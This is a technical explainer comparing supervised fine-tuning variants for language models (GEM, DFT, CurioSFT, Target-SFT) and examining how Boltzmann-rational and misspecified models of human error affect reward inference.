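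An example with two levers shows what the weights do. Suppose the right lever always works, the left one works half the time, and the demonstrator pulls each equally often. Two-thirds of the successful demonstrations then show the right lever. A model trained on them with ordinary SFT pulls the right lever 67% of the time, for an average reward of 0.83.

The model pulls the right lever with probability 67% and the left with 33%, while the demonstrator pulled each with probability 50%, so the weights are 1.33 for right and 0.67 for left. Fitting the model to the reweighted data raises its probability of pulling the right lever to 80%. The next two rounds raise it to 89% and then 94%, and the model ends up always pulling the right lever.

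Unlike DFT, this method divides by the demonstrator's probability. If both levers always worked and the demonstrator pulled the left one 60% of the time, the weights would all be 1 and the model would stay at 60%. DFT would move the model towards always pulling the left lever, because the demonstrator pulled it more often. Importance weighting therefore favours answers that succeed more often, and it needs a filter that identifies successful answers.

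Computing the weights also requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which are unknown when the demonstrator is a person. Qin and Springenberg estimate them by first training a model to imitate the full, unfiltered dataset. Very large or small weights make training erratic, so implementations limit them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, for example, kept them between 0.2 and 1.8 in its comparison.

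On curated reasoning data, Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both scores are better than those of ordinary SFT on the same data. The AIME score is 20 problems out of 30, so two lucky answers would change it by nearly 7 points.

### GEM takes probability from fewer tokens

GEM, the method of Li and colleagues, aims to preserve variety. They illustrate it with four tokens that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the demonstrator wrote the third. Ordinary SFT changes the four scores in proportion to

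$$(-0.4,\,-0.3,\,0.8,\,-0.1) = 0.4\,(-1,0,1,0) + 0.3\,(0,-1,1,0) + 0.1\,(0,0,1,-1)$$

Each term moves some score from one token to the observed one. (The paper prints the first vector as $(-1,0,0,1)$. This must be a slip, since the sum would then raise the fourth token.)

The simplest form of GEM instead takes score only from the model's current favourite, and stops when the observed token becomes the favourite. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

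| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (observed) | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, one step | 26.1% | 21.7% | 43.4% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary SFT, two steps | 16.5% | 14.3% | 62.6% | 6.6% |
| Simplest GEM, one step | 27.7% | 31.0% | 30.9% | 10.3% |
| Simplest GEM, two steps | 26.9% | 22.1% | 40.9% | 10.1% |

The first GEM step moves probability from token 1 to the demonstrator's token. That leaves token 2 narrowly the most likely, so the second step moves probability from token 2. GEM then stops. A program that always picks the most likely token will now write what the demonstrator wrote, but the alternatives keep 59% of the probability. Ordinary SFT would keep raising the probability of the demonstrator's token towards 100%.

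The version of GEM used in the experiments is less abrupt. It lowers each token's score in proportion to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, $s_k \propto \pi_k^{1/\kappa}$. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives ordinary SFT, and values near 0 give the simplest form. Li and colleagues used 0.7, which turns the first update into $(-0.46, -0.31, 0.83, -0.06)$, not far from the ordinary one. This version has no stopping rule, so when the same answer is repeated, it only slows the model's approach to certainty. For example, when there are two tokens and the observed one has reached 99%, its score rises by 0.0014 per step, compared with 0.01 under ordinary SFT.

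With unlimited fresh demonstrations, training settles when the sharpened copy matches the demonstrators' distribution $p$. The model itself is then flatter than the demonstrators:

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\kappa}$$

The same policy minimises the reverse divergence with a bonus for entropy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) - \alpha H(\pi)$, when $\alpha = 1/\kappa - 1$. To see why, write the expression out as

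$$(1+\alpha)\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\ln p(y),$$

which is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $p(y)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. Without the bonus, the best policy is $p$ itself, so the extra variety comes entirely from the bonus.

Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary SFT, which may seem simpler than GEM, works badly. The bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, and in Li and colleagues' test the model inserted fragments of other languages into its sentences. GEM avoids this problem but can also amplify mistakes. If demonstrators suggest nuts 90% of the time and apricots 10%, the target under GEM with $\kappa = 0.7$ is 82% nuts and 18% apricots. This helps if apricots are a neglected good answer, but if they are a mistake, GEM nearly doubles how often the model makes it.

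Li and colleagues tested GEM by training Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models. GEM raised the entropy of the model's predictions from 0.42 to 0.76. Its single answers were about as good as those from ordinary SFT, and the gain came from drawing many:

| | Ordinary SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
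| Programming problems solved, 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Chat, win rate against GPT-4, one answer | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat, win rate against GPT-4, best of 32 answers | 47.3% | 50.4% |

A reward model both chose the best chat answer and estimated the win rate, so the programming result is better evidence. GEM also reduced forgetting. The average score across six general tests fell 0.3 points below the pretrained model's, compared with 1.5 points after ordinary SFT.

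### Protecting variety only where there is a choice

GEM treats a digit in a calculation in the same way as the first word of a new argument. SED-SFT, from Chen and colleagues, adds a penalty only at positions where the model sees several options. It adds up the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at each position, and applies the penalty at roughly the 30% of positions where this sum is lowest. There the loss becomes

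$$-\ln \pi_y + \left(\pi_y - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

The penalty is meant to pull the observed token's probability, $\pi_y$, towards 50% and leave room for other tokens, but the log loss is stronger. The derivative of their sum with respect to $\pi_y$ is $-1/\pi_y + 2\pi_y - 1$, which stays negative until $\pi_y$ reaches 1. The penalty therefore never stops $\pi_y$ from rising, although at 90% it reduces the upward push to 28% of what the log loss alone would give.

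SED-SFT's gain with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also depends on the settings. Applying the penalty to 80% of positions instead of 30% lowered the average score after reinforcement learning from 37.7% to 34.2%, and ranking positions by only the most likely token lowered it to 34.7%. Both are below ordinary SFT's 35.7%.

*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents CurioSFT, which takes alternatives to the demonstrated answer from the model itself. A slowly updated copy of the model acts as a teacher and runs at a higher temperature, which spreads out its probabilities without changing their order. The model learns from the demonstration and the teacher's flatter distribution at the same time. CurioSFT sets the temperature for each token and aims to add up to 0.5 nats of entropy where the teacher's entropy is high and almost none where it is low. For example, the target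 is an extra 0.42 nats at a token with an entropy of 2, but 0.04 at a token with an entropy of zero.

A simpler experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this selectivity. They added a plain entropy bonus to SFT and tested the model on general knowledge and science questions. The average score was 51.3% with ordinary SFT, 50.4% with the bonus on every token, and 52.3% with the bonus on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

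### What happened when rivals tested each other's methods

The SED-SFT and CurioSFT papers also tested GEM and DFT, which gives some evidence from people who didn't invent those two methods. Both studies fine-tuned models on mathematics, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model. Wang and colleagues used 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and Chen and colleagues used 20,000 examples from a public dataset. The table gives the difference from ordinary SFT in percentage points, after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning.

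| | Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | −2.4, then −0.5 | −1.7, then −3.0 | +0.8, then +2.5 |
| DFT | +10.9, then −0.6 | +3.2, then −4.7 | −0.1, then +0.7 |
| Proximal SFT | not tested | not tested | +1.8, then +3.1 |
| SED-SFT | −1.0, then +1.2 | −0.2, then +2.1 | not tested |
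| CurioSFT | not tested | not tested | +2.5, then +5.0 |

In each study, the researchers' own method performed best after reinforcement learning, while GEM helped in one study and hurt in the other. None of these methods has a reliable advantage of more than a few points.

DFT's large early lead in Chen and colleagues' tests disappeared once reinforcement learning began, as one would expect if DFT concentrates the model on its most probable answers, leaving less for reinforcement learning to discover. DFT scored 51.3 on a measure of how similar a model's answers are to each other, compared with 43.1 for ordinary SFT and 35.6 for SED-SFT. Temperature may explain why the early lead appeared in only one study. Chen and colleagues sampled most tests at temperature 1, while Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.6, where the output of ordinary SFT models is already more concentrated. Chen and colleagues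 also started from instruction-trained models, so DFT may have done well partly by changing them less.

Models with higher entropy did not reliably improve more. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GEM left the model with an entropy of 0.66 and CurioSFT with 0.43, yet CurioSFT gained twice as much after reinforcement learning. Proximal SFT, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability, gained 3.1 points with an entropy of 0.32, almost the same as ordinary SFT's 0.31. It seems to matter more where the model puts its probability than how widely it spreads it. CurioSFT also improved the final scores of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B by 2.3 and 2.0 points, but each training step took about 25% longer.

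### A bad demonstration or a new fact?

Like the log loss, probability weighting can't distinguish an error from a fact the model hasn't learned yet. If a model assigns a probability of 2% to both a typing error and the right time for boiling an egg in the Andes, the weighting reduces their influence equally.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends the opposite weighting. It multiplies the gradient for each example by one minus the model's current chance of success, so that training concentrates on what the model can't yet do. The typing error and the correct time would then both get nearly full weight. The two approaches rest on opposite assumptions about what a low probability usually means, and neither uses evidence about the particular demonstration.

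Target-SFT, Xie and colleagues' own method, brings in a second opinion. Like DFT, it trusts the observed token in proportion to the model's probability, but it gives the rest to a blend of the model and a teacher:

$$A(k) \propto \pi(k)^{1-\eta}\,\pi_T(k)^{\eta}$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $\eta$ sets its influence. The teacher is usually the instruction-trained version of the same model. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the model gives the observed one a probability of 1%, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Its target probability is 24% if the teacher gives it 90%, but only 2% if the teacher also gives it 1%. The teacher can therefore raise the target for an unlikely token that DFT would have ignored.

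Xie and colleagues' tests of ordinary SFT and probability weighting on mostly model-written data, described earlier, also included Target-SFT and distillation, which relies mainly on the teacher's probabilities at every token. Five of the ten comparisons show the range of results:

| Model and subject | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Probability weighting | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
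| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics (NuminaMath-CoT) | 14.9% | 16.7% | 32.9% | 30.8% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (OpenR1) | 15.8% | 40.6% | 32.2% | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medicine | 20.9% | 33.0% | 36.5% | 33.9% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 22.6% | 47.4% | 38.6% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 48.5% | 40.4% | 47.4% | 50.2% | 52.7% |

Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten. Much of its advantage probably comes from the teacher, which has already had the kind of training the student lacks. In one test, the blend scored 39.1% with a constant weight of one half and 41.2% with a weight that depended on the model's probability. The OpenR1 comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also uneven, because the two methods that use a teacher were sampled at temperature 0.7 and the two that don't were sampled at temperature 1.

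The medical results are the closest test of whether probability weighting blocks new knowledge, since medical questions depend heavily on facts. Llama 3.1 8B started with a low score and ended about 9 points lower with probability weighting than with ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-7B started at 48.5%, and the weighting prevented most of the drop that ordinary SFT caused. Both results fit the worry about new knowledge well, but Llama 3.2 3B is an exception, because it started even lower than Llama 3.1 8B and still did better with the weighting. Average scores can't settle the question, because they don't show which unlikely tokens were errors and which were facts.

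Low probability from the teacher is also not a reliable sign of a mistake. Xie and colleagues show a demonstration that names a weekday as the answer to a calendar problem with no solution. The problem requires two dates 780 or 781 days apart to both fall on a Monday, but neither number is a multiple of seven. Of the demonstration's 460 tokens, the teacher gave high probability to 11 that the model being trained found unlikely, and both models gave low probability to 77. According to Xie and colleagues, tokens that both models find unlikely tend to be matters of style, such as "First" or "Thus", where other words would do just as well. Softening the loss on those tokens is reasonable, but it leaves the faulty argument in place.

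These problems could be worse with human demonstrators, but none of the comparisons of Target-SFT, GEM or CurioSFT tested them separately. Even with DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrator, Wang and colleagues' model gave the demonstrated tokens an average probability of 71%, compared with 76% for tokens it wrote itself. People's writing is probably further from the model's, so a method that discounts unlikely tokens would discount more of it, including its best parts. A teacher from the same model family may not help, because it is likely to share the student's mistakes. If both models are confident in the sea-level time, Target-SFT will treat the mountain cook's correct answer as noise.

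## How does the Boltzmann-rational model explain imperfect choices?

The Boltzmann-rational model explains an imperfect choice as a noisy attempt to get the most reward. It assumes that people are more likely to choose options with higher reward, so they make large mistakes less often than small ones. A learner can then infer what a person probably wanted from their choices, including their mistakes. The learner also has to assume how reliable the person is, and overestimating this usually does more harm than underestimating it.

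### From reward to probability

If option $c$ has reward $r(c)$, the model gives it the probability

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The rationality coefficient, beta ($\beta$), sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The model is again a softmax, with beta equal to one divided by the temperature.

Take the earlier example in which answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0:

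| Beta | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.004% | 0.98 |
| Growing without limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

When beta is 0, the person chooses at random. As beta grows without limit, the person's choices become optimal but not necessarily deterministic, because options that tie for best stay equally likely.

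The formula can't describe every demonstrator. No single beta fits the demonstrator in the earlier example, who chose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Choosing A twice as often as B requires a beta of about 3.5, but choosing A six times as often as C requires about 1.8. With a beta of 3.5, this person would choose C only 2% of the time.

### Why an exponential?

One justification goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds depend only on the difference in reward and rise with it. Suppose a lead of one point makes an option three times as likely, and three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The first is then three times as likely as the second, and the second three times as likely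 as the third, so the first must be nine times as likely as the third. If $\psi(d)$ is the odds for a lead of $d$ points, this means

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2)$$

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d)=e^{\beta d}$. Here $\beta$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The argument requires at least three options, because with two, any increasing function would work.

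Luce wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis asks how an artificial agent should choose. Pitis points out that the assumption fails when options resemble each other. Suppose someone picks nuts and apricots equally often, and we then list walnuts and almonds separately. If apricots, walnuts and almonds all have the same reward, the formula lowers the share of apricots from a half to a third, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. This is a problem for written answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. With beta at 3, a good answer with reward 1 and one wording would get 17% of the probability if the alternative were a useless answer with reward 0 and a hundred wordings.

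Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead start from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount $\epsilon$. Many distributions fit that description, and they choose the one with the highest entropy so as to add no further assumptions. To find it, we maximise

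$$-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c+\beta\Big(\sum_c p_c\,r(c)-r_{\max}+\epsilon\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_c p_c-1\Big)$$

where beta and $\lambda$ enforce the average reward and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_c$ to zero gives

$$-\ln p_c-1+\beta r(c)+\lambda=0,$$

so $p_c$ is proportional to $e^{\beta r(c)}$. Each shortfall corresponds to one value of beta. In the table, a shortfall of 0.40 means random choice and a shortfall of 0.10 means a beta of 3.

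Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent holds only for their version of satisficing, which fixes the average value of the chosen answers. Someone who accepts any answer worth at least 0.7 might choose A and B equally often and never C. This person would also average 0.90, but the formula predicts 63% for A, 34% for B and 3% for C. Maximum entropy is a reasonable rule for what to assume when only an average is known, but it is not evidence that people choose according to the formula.

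### Learning what taxi drivers want

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that explains someone's behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the maximum-entropy principle to this problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh as demonstrators and collected GPS data from them over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and modelled its reward as a weighted sum of those features.

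An earlier method looked for a policy whose routes had the same average features as the drivers' routes. If the reward really is a weighted sum of the features, such a policy has the same average reward as the drivers, whatever the weights. But many mixtures of routes have the same average features, especially when the drivers are imperfect. Of these, Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, in which the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The model has no separate beta because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling beta.

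The gradient used to fit each weight is the drivers' average for that feature minus its average under the current model. If the drivers average more interstate miles than the model predicts, training raises the reward for interstate miles until the two averages match.

The researchers then tested the model on 7,403 other trips, giving it only the start and destination of each. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The fastest route shared 72.4%. A method that looks for a reward under which the drivers' routes score clearly higher than all others reached 75.3%, but it has trouble with imperfect drivers because such a reward may not exist.

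### Working backwards from ten choices

Suppose a person chooses A eight times and B twice. One hypothesis is that A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, and the other is the reverse. Under the first, the person picks A with probability $p=e^\beta/(1+e^\beta)$ each time. The two hypotheses give the ten choices probabilities of $p^8(1-p)^2$ and $p^2(1-p)^8$, so the odds for the first are

$$\frac{p^8(1-p)^2}{p^2(1-p)^8}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^6=e^{6\beta}$$

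if both were equally plausible beforehand. With beta at 1, that is 403 to 1. The two choices of B weaken the case for A but don't overturn it.

If we assume that the person is strictly optimal, the first hypothesis cannot explain the choices of B, and the second cannot explain the choices of A. Both give the data a probability of zero, so the odds are zero divided by zero. A single slip is enough to cause this, no matter how many good choices the person makes.

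Adding a third hypothesis, that A and B are equally good, avoids the division by zero. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001, whatever the value of beta. Strict optimality rules out the other two hypotheses, which leads to the strange conclusion that A and B are equally good. The conclusion would be the same after 999 choices of A and one of B. The same problem arises with the taxi drivers because, as Ziebart and colleagues note, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere.

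| Assumed beta | Odds that A is better rather than B | Odds that A is better rather than equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 403 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 66 million to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 11 trillion to 1 | 1 to 23 |

A high beta therefore makes the learner extremely confident that B isn't better, and then leads it to infer that the options are equally good. This happens because two mistakes by such a reliable person would be very unlikely.

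Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many kinds of behaviour, which they call reward-rational choices. For each, a researcher must specify the person's options and the robot behaviour each option leads to. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. When someone switches a robot off, the options are pressing the button and doing nothing, so the learner can infer that standing still was probably better than whatever the robot was about to do. In a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours the person could have shown. That makes a demonstration very informative, but the learner has to guess the set of options, and a person writing an answer has usually considered only a few of the possible ones.

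### Choosing beta

A learner cannot infer beta from choices alone, because the formula depends only on beta times reward. Choosing A eight times out of ten fits a beta of 1.39 and a reward difference of 1 just as well as a beta of 0.139 and a difference of 10. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in games, where a highly rational player with low stakes looks the same as a highly irrational one with high stakes. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the learner only needs to rank A and B, but it does when the learner combines evidence from people, or from kinds of feedback, that differ in reliability.

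*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work mostly left beta at 1 or set it by rule of thumb. The paper estimates beta with a calibration task. The researcher tells people which reward to aim for, records their choices and finds the beta that makes those choices most likely. If someone who knows that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 picks A eight times out of ten, the estimate is $\ln(8/2)$, or about 1.39.

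They also give three propositions to explain why an overestimate is dangerous:

1. If the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed beta, so a low value does no harm.
2. The learner becomes more confident as the assumed beta rises.
3. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises.

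Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a choice whose reward is $g$ below that of the best option has probability at most $e^{-\beta g}$. Two mistakes that each fall 1 point short of the best option therefore multiply the likelihood of the true reward by at most $e^{-2\beta}$, which is 0.14 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.00005 at $\beta = 5$.

The first proposition is too strong as stated, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the formula. Suppose A is really worth 1 and B 0.5, and an optimal person always picks A. At any positive beta, a hypothesis that makes A worth 1 and B worth 0 gives those choices a higher probability than the true reward does, so the true reward is not the best fit. Inferring the wrong reward is harmless here, since both rewards favour A, but the proposition doesn't establish that underestimating beta is always safe.

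The experiments are better evidence for erring toward a low beta. In the first set, simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid whose coloured tiles carried different rewards. When they chose very noisily, assuming a beta of 1 led to much worse inferences than estimating it, and estimating it worked about as well as knowing the true value. When they were more reliable than assumed, underestimating beta did little harm. However, underestimating beta did hurt when the learner used it to choose which kind of feedback to request, because the learner undervalued people's reliable comparisons and requested poor demonstrations instead.

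Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people on the same kind of grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key in time. People could take as long as they liked over the comparisons. The researchers estimated beta from four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. The estimated beta worked better than a beta of 1 for demonstrations ($p=0.02$), but made no clear difference for comparisons ($p=0.34$), where people were already close to optimal. The benefit was largest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request ($p=0.0001$).

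Seven people is a small sample, and the method is hard to use outside a laboratory because giving a writer a known reward for a helpful answer is much harder than telling someone what a red tile is worth. Even a well-calibrated beta describes only average reliability, and reliability can vary from one choice to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore proposes a different beta for each comparison.

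Beta also affects which kind of feedback is worth collecting. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found it best to start with demonstrations and use comparisons later for fine adjustments. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations told the learner more when people were reliable (high beta), but comparisons told it more when they were unreliable (low beta), even with the same beta for both kinds of feedback. An unreliable demonstrator can choose any of a huge number of uninformative options, while a comparison can be limited to two informative ones.

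### Noise in each step or in the whole answer

The formula can apply to a whole sequence of actions or to each action separately. Ziebart and colleagues treat a route as one choice. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the version for single actions, in which the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

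Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally afterward, with later rewards usually counting for less. A person in this model chooses noisily but judges each action as if they will make no mistakes afterward.

The two versions can give different probabilities even when all the options are equally good. Suppose the answers "Nuts", "An apple" and "An orange" have the same reward. If the person chooses a whole answer, each has a probability of one third. If the person chooses word by word, "Nuts" and "An" each get 50%, because they lead to equally good results. "An apple" and "An orange" then split the 50% for "An", so each gets 25%. Ziebart and colleagues make this point with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The probabilities can even change for the return trip, because the routes then branch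 in a different order.

Word-by-word noise can also make a worse answer the most likely one. If "An apple" is worth 1, "An orange" 0.95 and "Nuts" 0.9, with beta at 1, the single-action version gives "Nuts" a probability of 48% and "An apple" 27%, while the whole-answer version gives them 32% and 35%. Word-by-word choices match the whole-answer probabilities only if each word's value is calculated from all the answers it could lead to, not just the best one.

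Which version describes people better probably depends on the task. In the taxi data, the whole-route model's predictions matched 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the single-action model, a small but statistically significant advantage. When chance affects what happens next, nobody can choose a whole sequence in advance, so Ghosal and colleagues model demonstrations action by action. Text has no such randomness, so either version can be used for it. A typing error looks like noise in a single action, while a badly chosen argument looks more like noise in the choice of a whole answer.

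### What the person wanted and what the person did

SFT and reward inference can learn different things from the same demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe imitation as recovering the expert's behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward that would lead to that behaviour. If the demonstrator chooses A eight times and B twice, SFT fits a policy that picks A 80% of the time. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, this policy earns 0.8 on average. A learner that infers that A is better and maximises the inferred reward always picks A and earns 1.

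In such a simple case, SFT followed by sampling at a temperature near zero gives the same result. A reward becomes more useful when the situation changes. If Pittsburgh opened a new bridge, a policy that copied the drivers' old routes would have no examples of crossing it, but a reward based on distance, road type and turns could still rank the routes that use it. Similarly, a reward can score an answer that no demonstrator wrote. Sun and van der Schaar suggest using reward models to filter out a language model's weaker answers.

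The advantage depends on restricting which rewards are possible. If every answer to every prompt could have any reward at all, then for any policy $\pi$ we could set

$$r(y)=\frac{\ln \pi(y)}{\beta}$$

and a Boltzmann-rational person with that reward would behave exactly like $\pi$. Fitting the reward would then be SFT under another name. The 22 features prevent this for the taxi drivers, because the same weights have to explain thousands of trips.

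The model also doesn't correct mistakes that most people share. When people choose repeatedly from the same options, it always assigns the highest reward to the most common choice. A learner using this model would infer from the earlier answers about boiling an egg in the Andes that people want the sea-level cooking time.

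## What goes wrong when the assumed model of human error is false?

A learner with a false model of human error can infer the wrong reward, and more demonstrations may only make it more confident in that reward. Some false assumptions do little harm, such as a wrong beta when there is plenty of data, but others can make the learner pursue what the person was trying to avoid. Behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which model of error is right, so every method for inferring rewards needs some assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour.

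### A demonstrator that no beta fits

The demonstrator in the earlier example gives answers A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases. No single beta fits these choices, since the relative frequency of A and C implies a beta of about 1.8, and that of A and B implies about 3.5. A person might behave like this if they judge quality carefully but occasionally misread the prompt and write something useless.

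A learner that has to infer the rewards can't detect the mismatch, because some set of rewards fits the answer frequencies perfectly. B is three times as common as C, and A is six times as common as C, so the learner places B $\ln 3/\ln 6 = 61\%$ of the way from C to A, whatever beta it assumes. The true figure is 80%, but more answers from the same person would only make the learner more confident in 61%. The order of the answers is right, but the error can still matter. Suppose a developer uses the inferred rewards to choose between a model that always gives B and one that gives A 70% of the time and C 30%. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, their true average rewards are 0.8 and 0.7. The learner scores them at 0.61 and 0.70, so the developer picks the worse model.

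### Which false assumptions are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question mathematically for a learner with unlimited data. A person with reward $R$ behaves according to $g(R)$, while the learner believes that people behave according to $f$. Both functions turn a reward into a policy. The learner looks for a reward $\hat R$ that explains the behaviour exactly:

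$$f(\hat R)=g(R)$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $\hat R$ is equivalent to $R$. The full definition also requires that the model never rules out behaviour the learner observes, and that the learner would infer an equivalent reward if the model were true. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

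The assumption that people are strictly optimal is not robust to any departure from optimality. The learner treats whatever a person does as the complete set of best actions, so any deviation causes an error in the inferred reward. If someone likes nuts and apricots equally but always picks nuts out of habit, the learner concludes that the person likes apricots less.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more tolerant, leading to the right optimal policies whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The demonstrator who prefers A meets this condition, so the learner correctly picks A. The learner misjudged B because the stronger standard holds only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, possibly with a different beta. The people who boil eggs in the Andes don't meet even the weaker standard, because most of them choose a wrong time.

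A wrong beta is harmless here because, with unlimited data and freely adjustable rewards, it only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. The earlier warning against overestimating beta still applies when there are only a few observed choices and a short list of candidate rewards.

A wrong discount rate does more damage. Many models of planning multiply a reward by a discount rate, such as 0.9, for every step the person has to wait for it. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner can infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies if it assumes the wrong rate or is mistaken about what the person's actions lead to. Suppose a plan gives a reward of 900 now and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. At a rate of 0.9, the two cancel exactly, so a learner that assumes this rate can include both in its inferred reward or leave both out without changing the behaviour it predicts. At a rate of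 0.91, they add up to a loss of 10. If the other rewards at stake total about 1, the inferred reward could be useless to a person whose real rate is 0.91.

### Can a small mistake cause a large error?

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate need not lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed a year earlier that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards, which is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the rankings are opposite. This distance can reach about 0.5 however small the error in the discount rate.

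Small errors in the observed behaviour can push the distance close to 1. A Boltzmann-rational person with a beta of 1 picks A 50.25% of the time if they value A 0.01 points above B, and 49.75% of the time if they value B 0.01 points above A. Two opposite rewards therefore produce behaviour that differs by only half a percentage point. This hardly matters if the options are almost equally good, but a very unreliable person, with a beta of 0.01, would behave the same way if A were worth a full point more than B.

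Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. It concerns actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. Under the true reward, this demonstrator is very strongly drawn to exactly the recorded actions, say an angle of 12.3456 degrees, but not to angles slightly to either side. This tendency affects such a small range of possible actions that it barely changes the overall distribution, but that range includes all of the data. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, which seems fair.

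Their positive result limits the error when the model is wrong in a less contrived way. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the true reward, $\hat\theta$ for the learner's estimate, $\pi$ for the person's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person gets into. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The result requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, seen as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least $c$. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.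 Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition.

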